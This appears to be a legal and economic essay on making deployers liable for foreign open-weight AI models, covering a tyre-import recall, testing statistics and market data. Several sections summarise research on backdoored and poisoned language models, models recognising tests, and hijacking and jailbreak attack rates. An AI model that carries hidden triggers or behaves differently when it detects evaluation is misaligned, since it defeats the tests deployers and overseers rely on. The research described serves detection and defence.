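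A product that meets the relevant published European standards is presumed safe for the risks they cover. If there is no such standard, the company has to show that the product is safe another way. Article 6 requires it to consider a product's "evolving, learning and predictive functionalities" where relevant, but does not specify a test for them. The regulation is too recent for there to be much evidence on whether it has reduced injuries.

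### An importer that could not afford a recall

Foreign Tire Sales was a family-owned importer in New Jersey with 16 employees, including a full-time tyre engineer, according to its *Tire Recall* notice. In 2007 it became responsible for recalling hundreds of thousands of tyres it had not made.

The importer had checked the tyres before buying them, according to its lawyer's account in *Non-Compliance Information Report* (Lavigne, 2007). The importer's engineer had discussed the design with the Chinese manufacturer, Hangzhou Zhongce Rubber, and in 2001 sample tyres ran for 40,000 miles without their layers separating. The manufacturer later left out the gum strip, a piece of rubber that helps hold the steel belts together, without telling the importer.

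Foreign Tire Sales became suspicious in October 2005, when warranty claims rose sharply. The manufacturer assured the company that nothing was wrong. According to the importer, the manufacturer admitted the change in September 2006 but would not provide copies of the design documents or identify the affected tyres.

A month before that admission, a van fitted with one of the tyres had rolled over in Pennsylvania, killing two passengers and leaving a third with a brain injury. The families sued in May 2007. In June, Foreign Tire Sales told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) that up to 450,000 tyres could be affected and that a recall would bankrupt it. Safety Research & Strategies (2007) credits the families' lawsuit with prompting that report, so in this case the threat of liability led the importer to report a defect when its legal duty to do so had not.

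According to The Washington Times (2007), NHTSA told the company that its inability to pay was "not acceptable" as an excuse and that it faced penalties of up to $16.4 million. Modern Tire Dealer's *Court of opinion* reports that the agency's head told senators the law had no "hardship exemption".

The importer had estimated that recalling all 450,000 tyres would cost up to $80 million. In August it recalled 255,000 instead, at an estimated cost of $20 million, according to CBS News' *Importer Recalls Chinese-Made Tires*. It had reportedly set aside only $8–9 million and planned to replace tyres until the money ran out. Safety Research & Strategies expected owners to return at most 30% of the tyres, which would cost about $6 million by the importer's estimate.

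The recall was therefore affordable partly because most owners would not respond. Other tyre recalls have had low return rates too. Toyo Tire Holdings of Americas' *Recall Quarterly Report 23T-007* (2025) shows that the company had remedied 1,627 of 14,194 tyres, or 11%, after five quarters. Some of the others had presumably worn out, but an importer can carry out a recall and still leave many defective products in use.

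Foreign Tire Sales survived and was still filing reports on a later recall in 2023. The manufacturer denied that the 2007 tyres were defective and pointed out that it had received only 11 claims for property damage. Both companies agreed that the tyres met federal safety standards, but that had not settled whether they were safe.

The importer also sued the manufacturer for $80 million, but had to serve the lawsuit through China's Ministry of Justice. Federal law required the manufacturer to have an American agent for receiving legal papers, and its agent was the importer itself, Foreign Tire Sales.

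Vehicle importers had to show that they could pay for a recall, but importers of tyres and other parts did not. Senator Sherrod Brown proposed making importers post a bond. According to NHTSA staff, recalls had already put other small importers out of business, including one run by college students in California.

### Which of these conditions exist for AI models

These duties work best when importers know what can go wrong and can test for it using accepted methods, inspect the supplier and withdraw a bad product. The tyre case adds another condition, that the importer is still selling the product it tested.

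| Condition | Imported food | Downloaded weights | Model on the developer's own service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known hazards | Mostly | For some narrow uses | For some narrow uses |
| Accepted tests | For many hazards | Few | Few |
| Access to the producer | Often, through a contract | Usually none | Only if the developer agrees |
| Product stays the same | No, so importers repeat checks | Yes, unless the deployer changes it | Only if the developer keeps it the same |
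| Withdrawal | Possible but incomplete | Each deployer can replace its own copy | The developer can withdraw it for everyone |

The medication company could do a reasonable hazard analysis. Pharmacists already know how dosing errors happen, for instance when someone confuses milligrams with micrograms or overlooks a patient's kidney disease. A company that offers a general-purpose chatbot would find it much harder to list the hazards, because users can ask it about anything.

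Testing is harder. A laboratory can measure the lead in a toy and compare it with a legal limit, but there is no such limit on how often a language model may get a dose wrong. The company could measure the error rate and still not know whether a regulator or jury would find it acceptable.

The company also has no contract that would let it inspect the Chinese laboratory. It would learn less from a visit than a food importer learns from visiting a factory, since an auditor would mainly need the training data and the laboratory's internal test results. Under a rule like FDA's, a wrong dose would be serious enough to call for an annual audit, so the company would have to justify relying on its own tests instead. Very small food importers can use a written assurance, but one would be hard to get from a laboratory whose licence disclaims all warranties.

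The company is better off than Foreign Tire Sales, though, because it has the complete model and the laboratory cannot secretly change a file that the company has already downloaded. The results of testing one copy therefore apply to every identical copy that the company runs in the same way. A deployer that uses the developer's own service has less protection, because the developer could change the model after the tests, much as the manufacturer changed the tyres.

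If the company runs the app on its own servers, it can also replace the model for all its users in a single update, whereas a tyre importer has to persuade customers to go to a dealer. But nobody can recall the copies that other companies have downloaded, and customs cannot intercept downloads, so a regulator would have to find the deployers itself.

A duty to check open-weight models could therefore include the hazard analysis, record-keeping and corrective action found in import law. It would have to rely mainly on the deployer's own tests of the model instead of factory audits.

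## Whether deployers can evaluate models they did not build

A deployer's own tests can find faults that appear often in normal use. They are much less likely to find a rare fault, and they may never find one that somebody planted.

### What a deployer can and cannot check

The medication company in the dosing example can write several hundred realistic questions, ask a pharmacist to work out the correct doses, and count how often the app gets them wrong. It can try to provoke dangerous answers, for instance by leaving out the patient's age or insisting on a higher dose. It can put the same questions to three other models and pick the one that makes the fewest mistakes.

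The company can also make the app safer without changing the model. A few lines of ordinary software could filter out any dose above the maximum on the drug's label. The company could limit the app to adults and to 50 common drugs. After launch, it could have a pharmacist review a sample of answers every week and look into complaints.

But the company usually cannot inspect the training data. NVIDIA's *Kimi K2 Thinking* page, which describes one of Moonshot AI's models for NVIDIA's customers, lists the collection and labelling of the training data as "Undisclosed". The company also cannot read the weights to find out why the model gave a wrong dose, because the file contains billions of unlabelled numbers.

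Some campaigners think deployers can do very little. The advocacy group ARI opposes a federal bill that would let states regulate how companies deploy AI but not how they develop it. ARI's *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* argues that "all core safety work" happens at the developer, and that deployers have no access to training data or weights.

A deployer can change an open-weight model by downloading it and retraining it on worked dosing problems, though the deployer might then count as having substantially modified the model. A deployer can also make a dosing app much safer without the developer's involvement, for example by adding a filter that stops 99 out of 100 overdoses.

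ARI's argument is stronger for discrimination. A filter can check a drug dose against the drug's known maximum. But if a model slightly underrates older job applicants, no single answer is obviously wrong, so a filter can't catch the bias. A deployer could detect the pattern by comparing many applications that differ only in age, but might need to retrain the model or stop using it to fix the problem.

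### What access to the weights adds

A deployer can test a model by asking it questions whether it has the weights or uses the developer's own service. Having the weights makes some further checks possible, but it also means giving up some protections:

| Task | Downloaded weights | Developer's own service |
|---|---|---|
| Test the deployer's own use | Yes | Yes |
| Repeat a test later on the identical model | Yes | Only if the developer keeps that version |
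| Examine the model's internal activity | Yes, with specialist skill | Usually not |
| Scan for hidden faults | Partly | Usually not |
| Benefit from the developer's filters and monitoring | No | Often |

The last row matters when a deployer reads published test results. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department office that evaluates AI models, tested a Beijing company's model for its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Staff downloaded the weights and ran them on their own cloud servers. CAISI warns that tests through Z.ai's own service might give different results, especially on security and safeguards. It also notes that anyone who runs an open-weight model can remove its safeguards.

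### How many tests a rare failure takes

Suppose the app gives a dangerous dose in a fraction *p* of its answers. The chance that one test shows no failure is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* independent tests all show none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A company that sees no failures can work out the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with that result. By convention, this is the rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

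(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small values of *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p*, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

The table applies the rule to an app that gives 10,000 answers a day:

| Tests with no failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Dangerous answers a year at that rate |
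|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 36,500 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,650 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 365 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | About 37 |

The true rate may be far lower than the bound, but the tests alone cannot show that. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so the company would need roughly 474,000 tests to support the same claim of 1 in 100,000. If it rewrites the model's instructions in response, it has a different system and has to restart the tests from zero.

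The tests also have to be independent. Asking one question in five slightly different ways reveals something about the model's randomness, but much less about other patients and other drugs, so 300,000 variations on a few hundred questions would not support a bound of 1 in 100,000.

The company can reach the same figure with far fewer tests by testing the model and the filter separately. If 3,000 realistic questions produce no overdose, the model's overdose rate is probably below 1 in 1,000. If the filter then blocks all of 300 known overdoses, it probably misses fewer than 1 in 100. Multiplying the two bounds gives 1 in 100,000 after 3,300 tests. The confidence is a little lower, at least 90% instead of 95%, because either bound could be wrong. The 300 overdoses also have to resemble the ones the model would produce. A filter based on the maximum dose would miss a normal adult dose that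 is too high for someone with failing kidneys, as well as any dose that is too low.

Another way to reduce the number of tests needed is to estimate how likely each question is to produce a bad answer, even if it has not yet done so. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) found that the highest of these probabilities rose predictably as the number of questions grew, which let the team forecast failures at up to about a thousand times as many questions as it had tested. A company using this method might learn from a few thousand tests what to expect from a few million answers.

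### Why unusual conditions defeat the arithmetic

The rule of three bounds the average failure rate over the kind of questions in the test. Suppose the model gets the dose wrong whenever a user gives their weight in stones, and one American user in a million does so. A set of 300,000 realistic tests has only a 26% chance of including even one such question. If the model passes them all, the bound is still correct for American users. But if the company then launches in Britain, where many people weigh themselves in stones, the failure becomes common and the bound no longer applies.

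Forecasting has the same weakness. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) explains that if a model's results on common inputs carry little information about its results on rare ones, nobody can predict its rare failures from common inputs alone. Leaving out a type of input also makes the forecast too optimistic.

A careful company would test unusual groups directly instead of waiting for them to turn up in a random sample. Three hundred questions about patients with kidney disease would bound the error rate for that group at 1 in 100. This works only for conditions the company thinks to test, and some conditions that affect a model are hard to guess.

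The security company CrowdStrike found an example in DeepSeek-R1. Its *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes a test that combined each of 50 programming tasks with 121 versions of the model's instructions, most of which mentioned a type of customer or a place unrelated to the task. The researchers ran every combination five times, for 30,250 answers per model.

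When the instructions mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2% of R1's programs had severe security flaws, compared with 19% without any such mention. References to the Uyghurs and to Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also made the code significantly less secure.

The exact size of the effect is uncertain. Each version of the instructions produced only 250 answers, and the most striking result out of 121 is likely partly luck. Another AI model scored the code, and it was 91% accurate on the 85 answers a person also checked. CrowdStrike also sells security products. The pattern across several politically sensitive subjects is more convincing than the Tibet figure alone.

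CrowdStrike doubts that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggests that the insecure code may be a side effect of training R1 to follow the Chinese Communist Party's values, in which case DeepSeek itself may not have known about it. A deployer that tested R1 only on ordinary programming tasks would have been unlikely to notice the problem.

The language of a question can also affect a model's answers. In November 2025, CAISI asked Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking about politically sensitive subjects. Its answers agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese, but only 7% in English. Neither study is about medicine, but both show why the medication company should test with its real instructions in every language it offers.

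### Faults that somebody planted

A backdoor is a fault that someone plants in a model so that the model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. Random testing is a poor way to find a backdoor, because whoever planted it can choose a trigger that ordinary users never type.

The developer may not know about the backdoor either. Laboratories train models on huge amounts of text from the public web, and outsiders can add to that text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters to see how much poisoned text it takes to plant a backdoor. They used a harmless backdoor that made a model produce gibberish.

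About 250 bad documents were enough at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training text. One hundred documents were not enough. The experiments do not show whether the same number would work on today's largest models, or for a subtler fault such as a slightly wrong dose. But they suggest that a laboratory cannot rely on a large training set to dilute a few bad documents.

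### When detection is impossible

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that nobody can detect certain backdoors in a reasonable amount of time. In its example, a bank hires an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company could plant a backdoor that would get any loan approved when a few digits of the application were changed, and the bank's accuracy tests would look normal.

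The paper contains two main proofs:

- **Someone who can only ask the model questions.** A dishonest trainer can add a backdoor to any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. Without the secret key, nobody can feasibly find even one input on which the altered model behaves differently from the original. The proof assumes that digital signatures, which protect online banking among other things, are secure.
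- **Someone who has the complete model and its training data.** Even this person cannot tell whether some models have a backdoor. The proof covers only a few simple training methods, and it assumes that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve.

The first proof is a problem for a deployer that uses a developer's own service, because it can only ask the model questions. The second does not cover modern language models, so it does not show that inspecting their weights is futile. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that a customer could instead verify how the trainer produced the model, but that requires the trainer's cooperation, which the medication company does not have.

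A more recent result limits what an attacker can hide by poisoning training data. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers backdoors that a model learns only from training examples labelled to show when it should misbehave. If the model can learn this trigger rule, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn it in the same way, so a rule too hard for the defender to learn would not produce a working backdoor. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters were consistent with this argument.

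The defender still needs examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor, which Kaneko's proof does not provide. They may come from deliberate attempts to break the model or from an investigation after something goes wrong. The method could therefore help the medication company prevent a second injury, but it probably would not prevent the first.

### Tools that look for hidden faults

Researchers have also built scanners that check a model's weights for signs of a backdoor. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes one that needs no prior knowledge of the trigger. It relies on the fact that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that taught them to misbehave, and that they show unusual internal activity when a trigger appears.

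The scanner found 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). This is a good result from a small sample. By the arithmetic above, no false alarms on 13 models is consistent with a false alarm rate of about one in five.

The largest model in the trial had 14 billion parameters, while DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion. Microsoft also reports that the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response. A backdoor that changed doses would probably produce a different answer for each patient, which would make it harder to detect. Microsoft recommends using the scanner alongside other defences.

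In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) compare a suspect model with one they trust. They train the trusted model to imitate the suspect's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The trusted model learns the suspect's normal behaviour, but not what the suspect does in rare situations. They then give both models a wider range of prompts and look for the subjects on which the two differ most.

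The team tested this method on models that included Chinese ones, ranking 518 groups of prompts by how suspicious each looked. The prompts included some close to the backdoors' triggers, which the team had added on the assumption that any large collection would contain a few. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, the method scored 0.78 for a backdoor about Harry Potter that the team had planted, against 0.18 for a random order. For a backdoor that responded only to one exact string of characters, it scored 0.40, against 0.17 for a random order. The method therefore gives an investigator subjects to look into, but low scores on every subject would not prove that a model has no backdoor.

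Both tools require access to the model's weights, so a deployer using a hosted service could not run them. A 40-person company could hire someone to try them on an open-weight model. But it would be hard to show that every careful company should do so, since the tools are new and their makers have tested them on much smaller models than many deployers use.

### Models that recognise tests

Test results are also less reliable if a model behaves differently when it is being tested. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would score 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In each of the three families of closed models,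 the newest model scored highest.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) notes that researchers have found the same ability in open-weight models. In all six models it examined, internal activity differed between test prompts and real ones.

A model that can recognise a test may not behave differently because of it, and *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites evidence in both directions. Knecht and colleagues found that reasoning models behaved much the same when they stated that they were being tested. But one outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches what its developer intends) because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

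For the medication company, a model recognising tests is probably a smaller problem than rare inputs. A model that confuses milligrams with micrograms will probably do so whether or not it recognises a test. The company can also make its tests more like normal use, and harder to recognise, by using real questions from users who have agreed to this, with their names removed.

### What testing costs

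Getting answers from a model is cheap. CAISI (2026) lists DeepSeek's prices for its V4 Pro model as $1.74 per million tokens of input and $3.48 per million tokens of output, where a token is a word or part of a word. Checking the answers costs much more if a person has to do it:

| Step | Assumption | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Get 300,000 short answers | 1,000 tokens in and 1,000 out for each | $1,600 |
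| Get 300,000 answers with long reasoning | 1,000 tokens in and 10,000 out for each | $11,000 |
| Have pharmacists check 300,000 answers | One minute each at $70 an hour | $350,000 |
| Have pharmacists check 3,000 answers | One minute each at $70 an hour | $3,500 |

These are rough estimates, and a company that runs the weights on rented servers would pay for computer time instead of tokens. Still, a company with $500,000 in assets could easily afford to check 3,000 answers but hardly afford to check 300,000.

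The company could use another AI model as the checker, as CrowdStrike did. If the checker catches 90% of wrong doses and misses the rest at random, the company needs about 333,000 tests instead of 300,000. If both models make the same mistake about the same drug, extra tests do not help catch it.

For common drugs, ordinary software could compare each answer with a published dosing table at almost no cost, so the company could afford very large tests. But if a table can supply the correct dose, the app could have relied on it for the dose and used the model only to understand the user's question. The injured user's lawyer could present this as the safer design that American claimants often have to propose.

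There is little public evidence on how much testing small deployers do, or what they would pay an outside firm for a full evaluation. Basic testing of the dosing app would take a pharmacist and a programmer perhaps a few weeks. Scanning the model's weights for hidden faults requires machine learning specialists, and a company that chose a free model to save money may not employ any.

### Relying on other people's tests

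In principle, one good evaluation of an open-weight model could serve every deployer that downloads it. Developers publish some results, but they choose which tests to report. In DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro performed roughly as well as American models released about two months earlier. On tests that CAISI had committed to in advance, some of them unpublished, it performed more like a model released eight months earlier.

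CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's score on one well-known science test, which suggests that the gap came more from the choice of tests than from false reporting. Z.ai published coding results for GLM-5.2 but nothing on its resistance to attacks or its safeguards, which a deployer might care about more.

Under the Future of Life Institute's model bill, a court deciding whether an AI model is defective would consider whether the developer had tested it for the high-risk fields in which people would foreseeably use it, and whether the developer had documented known limitations in a form that deployers could use. This would give developers a reason to improve their testing and documentation, though a developer that cannot be sued would have less reason to do so.

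Government evaluations are more independent, though not free of politics. In September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). In NIST's announcement of the results, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the Commerce Secretary called relying on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted".

Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions designed to divert them from the user's task, an attack known as hijacking. When the testers used a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get around a model's refusals, the same DeepSeek model responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

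Later tests show why a deployer should not apply these figures to all Chinese models. In July 2026, CAISI tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks on GLM-5.2, and none succeeded. GLM-5.2 also withstood new attacks from an automated system for longer than other open-weight models did, though not for as long as closed American models. It refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused in ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did.

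CAISI was willing to publish results that favoured Chinese developers, such as its finding that V4 Pro cost less to use than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. Its comparison of safeguards also reflects what a deployer would get, because CAISI tested American models with their developers' filters on and Chinese models as a company would run them from downloaded weights.

None of this shows whether the medication company's app gets doses right. Jailbreaks matter little when an honest user asks a normal question, and hijacking matters only if the app reads outside material, such as an uploaded prescription. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American study, is narrower still, covering only how well the model can attack computer systems.

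Even an evaluation of dosing would not apply perfectly to every deployer, because each one sets up the model differently. When CAISI ran mathematics tests on GLM-5.2 without the short instructions that Z.ai recommends, the scores fell by 5–10%. The medication company's own instructions could easily affect its dose calculations as much. A compressed copy of a model also needs its own tests.

Shared evaluation could still save a lot of money. If ten companies with similar apps split the $350,000 bill for pharmacists, each would pay $35,000 and then test only its own instructions and filters. They would have to keep the questions private so that developers could not train on them. They would also need to agree on a method. According to NIST, an international network of government bodies has started work on this by publishing a list of key practices and open questions on measuring AI.

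### What the medication company could have found

Whether the company could have prevented the injury depends on why the model gave the wrong dose:

| Fault in the model | Could the company have found it before launch? |
|---|---|
| It confuses milligrams and micrograms in 1 answer out of 100 | Yes. With 300 realistic questions, it had a 95% chance of seeing the error at least once |
| It overlooks kidney disease | Yes, if it tested questions about such patients |
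| It makes mistakes only in Spanish | Only if it tested in Spanish |
| It gives a huge overdose in 1 answer out of 100,000 | Probably not, but a maximum-dose filter would have blocked it |
| A hidden trigger makes it give a huge overdose | Probably not, but the same filter would have blocked it |
| A hidden trigger makes it give a dose that is normal for most people but dangerous for this user | Probably not |

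If the cause was the unit error or kidney disease, the user would have a good negligence claim against a company that had not tested for it, because pharmacists know about both problems and the tests would have cost a few thousand dollars. The user could make a similar claim over a huge overdose if the company had no filter, even though the company could not have found the underlying fault.

Unlike the other faults in the table, the last would probably have caused the injury even with ordinary care. The company could still owe the full $2 million in the laboratory's place under the AI LEAD Act.

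The risk of a planted fault is harder to judge if the weights came from the pseudonymous uploader. The company could check whether the uploader had changed the model by comparing the file with the original, but only if it knew what the original was. If the file were identical to a well-known laboratory's release, the company would have ruled out tampering by the uploader and identified a developer that the user might be able to sue.

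## How the rule changes the choice of model

A deployer that doubts its own tests can still reduce its risk by choosing a different model. Fallback liability gives it a reason to switch, because it would have to pay for injuries that might otherwise cost it nothing. Whether it does depends on the models' prices, the chance of an injury and the deployer's assets.

Nobody has yet observed how deployers respond, because Congress has not passed the AI LEAD Act and the new European rules are only starting to apply. Estimates of the effects must therefore rely on economic theory and current market data.

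### Who can prevent the loss most cheaply

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that accident law should minimize the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. Courts should therefore usually place a loss on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent the accident most cheaply. That party will take every precaution that costs less than the injuries it prevents, and pay for the injuries that remain.

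The argument depends on this party understanding the risk and being able to act on it. If a court picks the wrong party, that party may still correct the mistake by paying the other to take precautions, but only if negotiating costs little.

In the dosing example, the Chinese laboratory could probably prevent a fault in the model most cheaply, but an American court cannot make it pay, and the medication company has no practical way to hire the laboratory to fix a model it gave away. The loss must therefore fall on the company or the injured user, and only the company can test the model, add a filter or choose another one.

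Calabresi's test therefore favours placing the loss on the company. The case is weaker if affordable testing would not have revealed the fault, because the company would have had no reason to think another model was safer.

### When it pays to switch

Suppose the medication company is choosing between two models. An American developer's model costs $100,000 a year, which includes the developer's expected liability (the average yearly cost of claims). The Chinese laboratory's open-weight model costs $30,000 a year to run. An injury would cause a $2 million loss and has probability *p* of happening in a given year.

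If the company never has to pay for the laboratory's faults, it saves $70,000 a year with the foreign model, however dangerous that model is. Under fallback liability, the foreign model really costs $30,000 plus the expected loss, so the company switches when:

30,000 + 2,000,000*p* > 100,000, which means *p* > 3.5%

At a 5% chance of a loss, the foreign model costs $130,000 including the expected loss, and the company would switch if it had no way to reduce that chance. But suppose that $20,000 a year of tests, and the fixes that follow from them, cut the chance to 2%. The total is then $30,000 for the model, $20,000 for the tests and $40,000 in expected loss, or $90,000, so the company keeps the foreign model and tests it.

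If testing always cut the risk by the same 60%, the company would start testing once the chance of an injury passed about 1.7% and would switch models only above 6.25%. Across that wide range, a company with enough money would respond to the rule by using the same model more carefully.

The calculation assumes the company knows the risk, which it usually won't. If the app gives 10,000 answers a day, a risk of 3.5% a year is about one serious injury per 100 million answers, which is far too rare for the company to measure by testing. It would have to guess, perhaps from how often the app gives dangerous answers and how often people act on them.

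### A company with less to lose

In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, the economist Steven Shavell (1986) showed that someone with $30,000 in assets treats a $100,000 liability exactly like a $30,000 one, because that person cannot pay more than they have. Under strict liability, such a person takes too little care and engages in risky activities too often. Shavell assumed that an accident causes a fixed loss, that victims can do nothing to prevent the accident, and that people know how much each precaution lowers the risk.

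The same thing happens if the medication company has only $500,000 to lose. At a 5% chance of injury, its expected loss is $25,000 a year instead of $100,000:

| Choice at a 5% chance of injury | Cost without fallback liability | Cost to a company that can pay $2 million | Cost to a company with $500,000 to lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic model | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Foreign model, untested | $30,000 | $130,000 | $55,000 |
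| Foreign model, tested | $50,000 | $90,000 | $60,000 |

The smaller company neither tests nor switches models. Without testing, it would switch only if the chance of an injury exceeded 14%. The user bears the rest of the risk, an average loss of $75,000 a year. Insurance might not solve this, because three-quarters of the premium for full cover would pay for losses that the company would never bear itself.

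Shavell found that negligence often works better for people with few assets, because someone who takes proper care owes nothing. Suppose a court would treat the $20,000 of tests as proper care. Under negligence alone, the small company pays $50,000 if it tests and $55,000 if it doesn't, so it tests.

Adding fallback liability can undo this, because testing would no longer free the company from liability when the laboratory is absent. The company's costs would again be $60,000 with tests and $55,000 without, so it would stop testing. The user's average unpaid loss would rise from $40,000 to $75,000 a year, even though the user could now collect $500,000 after an injury.

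In this example, the reversal affects only companies with between $400,000 and about $667,000 to lose. Poorer companies would not test under either rule, and richer ones would test under both. The reversal also depends on the company being confident that a jury would accept its tests as proper care.

Shavell also points out that under negligence, a careful company doesn't pay for the injuries that remain, so it may continue an activity too dangerous to be worthwhile. If tests cut the chance of injury only from 10% to 4%, the foreign model costs everyone $130,000 in total, more than the domestic one. The company still pays just $50,000, so it has no reason to switch unless a court finds that choosing such a model was itself careless.

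### What Chinese open-weight models offer

The price gap in the example is realistic. The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, commissioned a survey of nearly 400 American business decision-makers in September 2026. A Chinese newspaper's report on the results, *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳, 2026), gives average prices of about $0.13 per million tokens for open models and $0.70 for closed ones. If the foreign model in the example were cheaper by the same proportion, it would cost about $19,000 a year and the switching point would rise to about 4%.

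These averages compare different kinds of work, because companies often send easy tasks to cheap models. But some companies have replaced one model with another for the same work. 凤凰网's *美国企业开源AI支出89%流向中国模型，调用量连续28周超美国* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that the San Francisco start-up Lindy replaced Claude with DeepSeek-V4 as its default model in June. Lindy said its cost of running models fell by about 95%. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase nearly halved its AI spending after making two Chinese models the default for its engineers.

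How widely companies use open models depends on where one looks:

| Where | When | Open models' share of tokens | Open models' share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| American businesses in the Menlo Ventures survey | September 2026 | 19% | 4% |
| Vercel's AI Gateway, a service for developers | August 2026 | 56% | 14% |
| OpenRouter | Late November 2026 | 78% | Just over a quarter |

The first row comes from Menlo Ventures' *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (2026), the second from Vaughan-Nichols's *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (2026), and the third from OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026). Developers on Vercel and OpenRouter can change models easily, so the figures from both platforms probably overstate how much ordinary businesses rely on open models.

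Chinese models account for most of this use. In the survey, they received 89% of what American businesses spent on open models, including 61% for Moonshot AI's Kimi. Meta's Llama, the most popular American choice, received 7%. Chinese models still received less than 4% of these businesses' total spending on models. On OpenRouter, Chinese models processed 111 trillion of the 210 trillion tokens in the week ending 22 November, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026).

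The best Chinese open-weight model is about three months behind the best closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked for the first public closed model to match each open model's score on a capabilities index. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro had a score of 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leading closed model scored 368.

Other measures give somewhat longer gaps. The research group Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its index. Barry puts the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) shows the earlier Kimi K3 ahead of closed models at building websites but well behind at expert professional work. None of these indexes measures how often a model gets a drug dose wrong, so a three-month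 lag cannot be converted into a chance of injury.

A company can also get open weights from a developer that an American court can reach. Raschka puts the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, 177 days behind the closed models. A company that chose Ergo over Kimi to avoid fallback liability would be using a model about three months further behind.

### Why a foreign developer might set up locally

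Under fallback liability, deployers would pay more for a model whose developer an injured user could sue. In the example, the company that can pay $2 million spends $60,000 a year on tests and expected losses, on top of the model's running cost. If users could sue the laboratory and it had enough money to pay, the company could save most or all of that $60,000, so it would be willing to pay the laboratory up to that amount each year.

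Suppose the laboratory could reduce the chance of injury to 2% itself. Its expected liability would be $40,000 per customer, leaving $20,000 towards improving the model. With 50 such customers, it would have $1 million a year for work it needs to do only once. Calabresi's bargain could then happen after all, with deployers paying the party that can fix the model most cheaply.

The laboratory would have to fund an American subsidiary, because a subsidiary with no money would not get the deployer dismissed under the AI LEAD Act. Setting one up would also make the laboratory easier to sue over every copy of the model it had given away. A laboratory with few American customers would probably decide against it.

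A developer might also try to exclude the United States from its licence, as Tencent has done with Europe for some models. An American company that downloaded the model anyway would still be liable in the developer's place.

### Where the riskiest uses would go

Richer companies would test or replace foreign models, while poorer ones would be more likely to keep using them untested. At a 5% chance of injury, a company with $500,000 to lose pays $55,000 for its model, and a richer competitor pays $90,000. The poorer company can therefore charge less, and its users would collect the least after an injury.

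A large company could get the same advantage by putting a risky app into a subsidiary with few assets. People suing under the rule could then collect only from what the subsidiary owned, unless a court disregarded the separation between the two companies.

### Hosts between developers and deployers

If neither the laboratory nor the deployer can pay, the injured user might seek compensation from the model-serving platform that ran the weights. In *Holding Platforms Liable*, Hua and Spier (2024) analysed a similar problem for businesses such as Facebook and Amazon. In their model, a platform connects users with safe firms and harmful ones. Harmful firms gain more from each interaction than safe firms do, but they cause more harm than they gain. The platform charges every firm the same price and must pay for audits to find and block harmful firms.

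If firms can pay for all the harm they cause, the harmful ones stay away and the platform doesn't need to be liable. If firms are judgment-proof, making the platform liable can help. The platform may raise its price, which drives out harmful firms if they are less willing to pay than safe ones. If harmful firms are willing to pay more, the platform has to audit instead.

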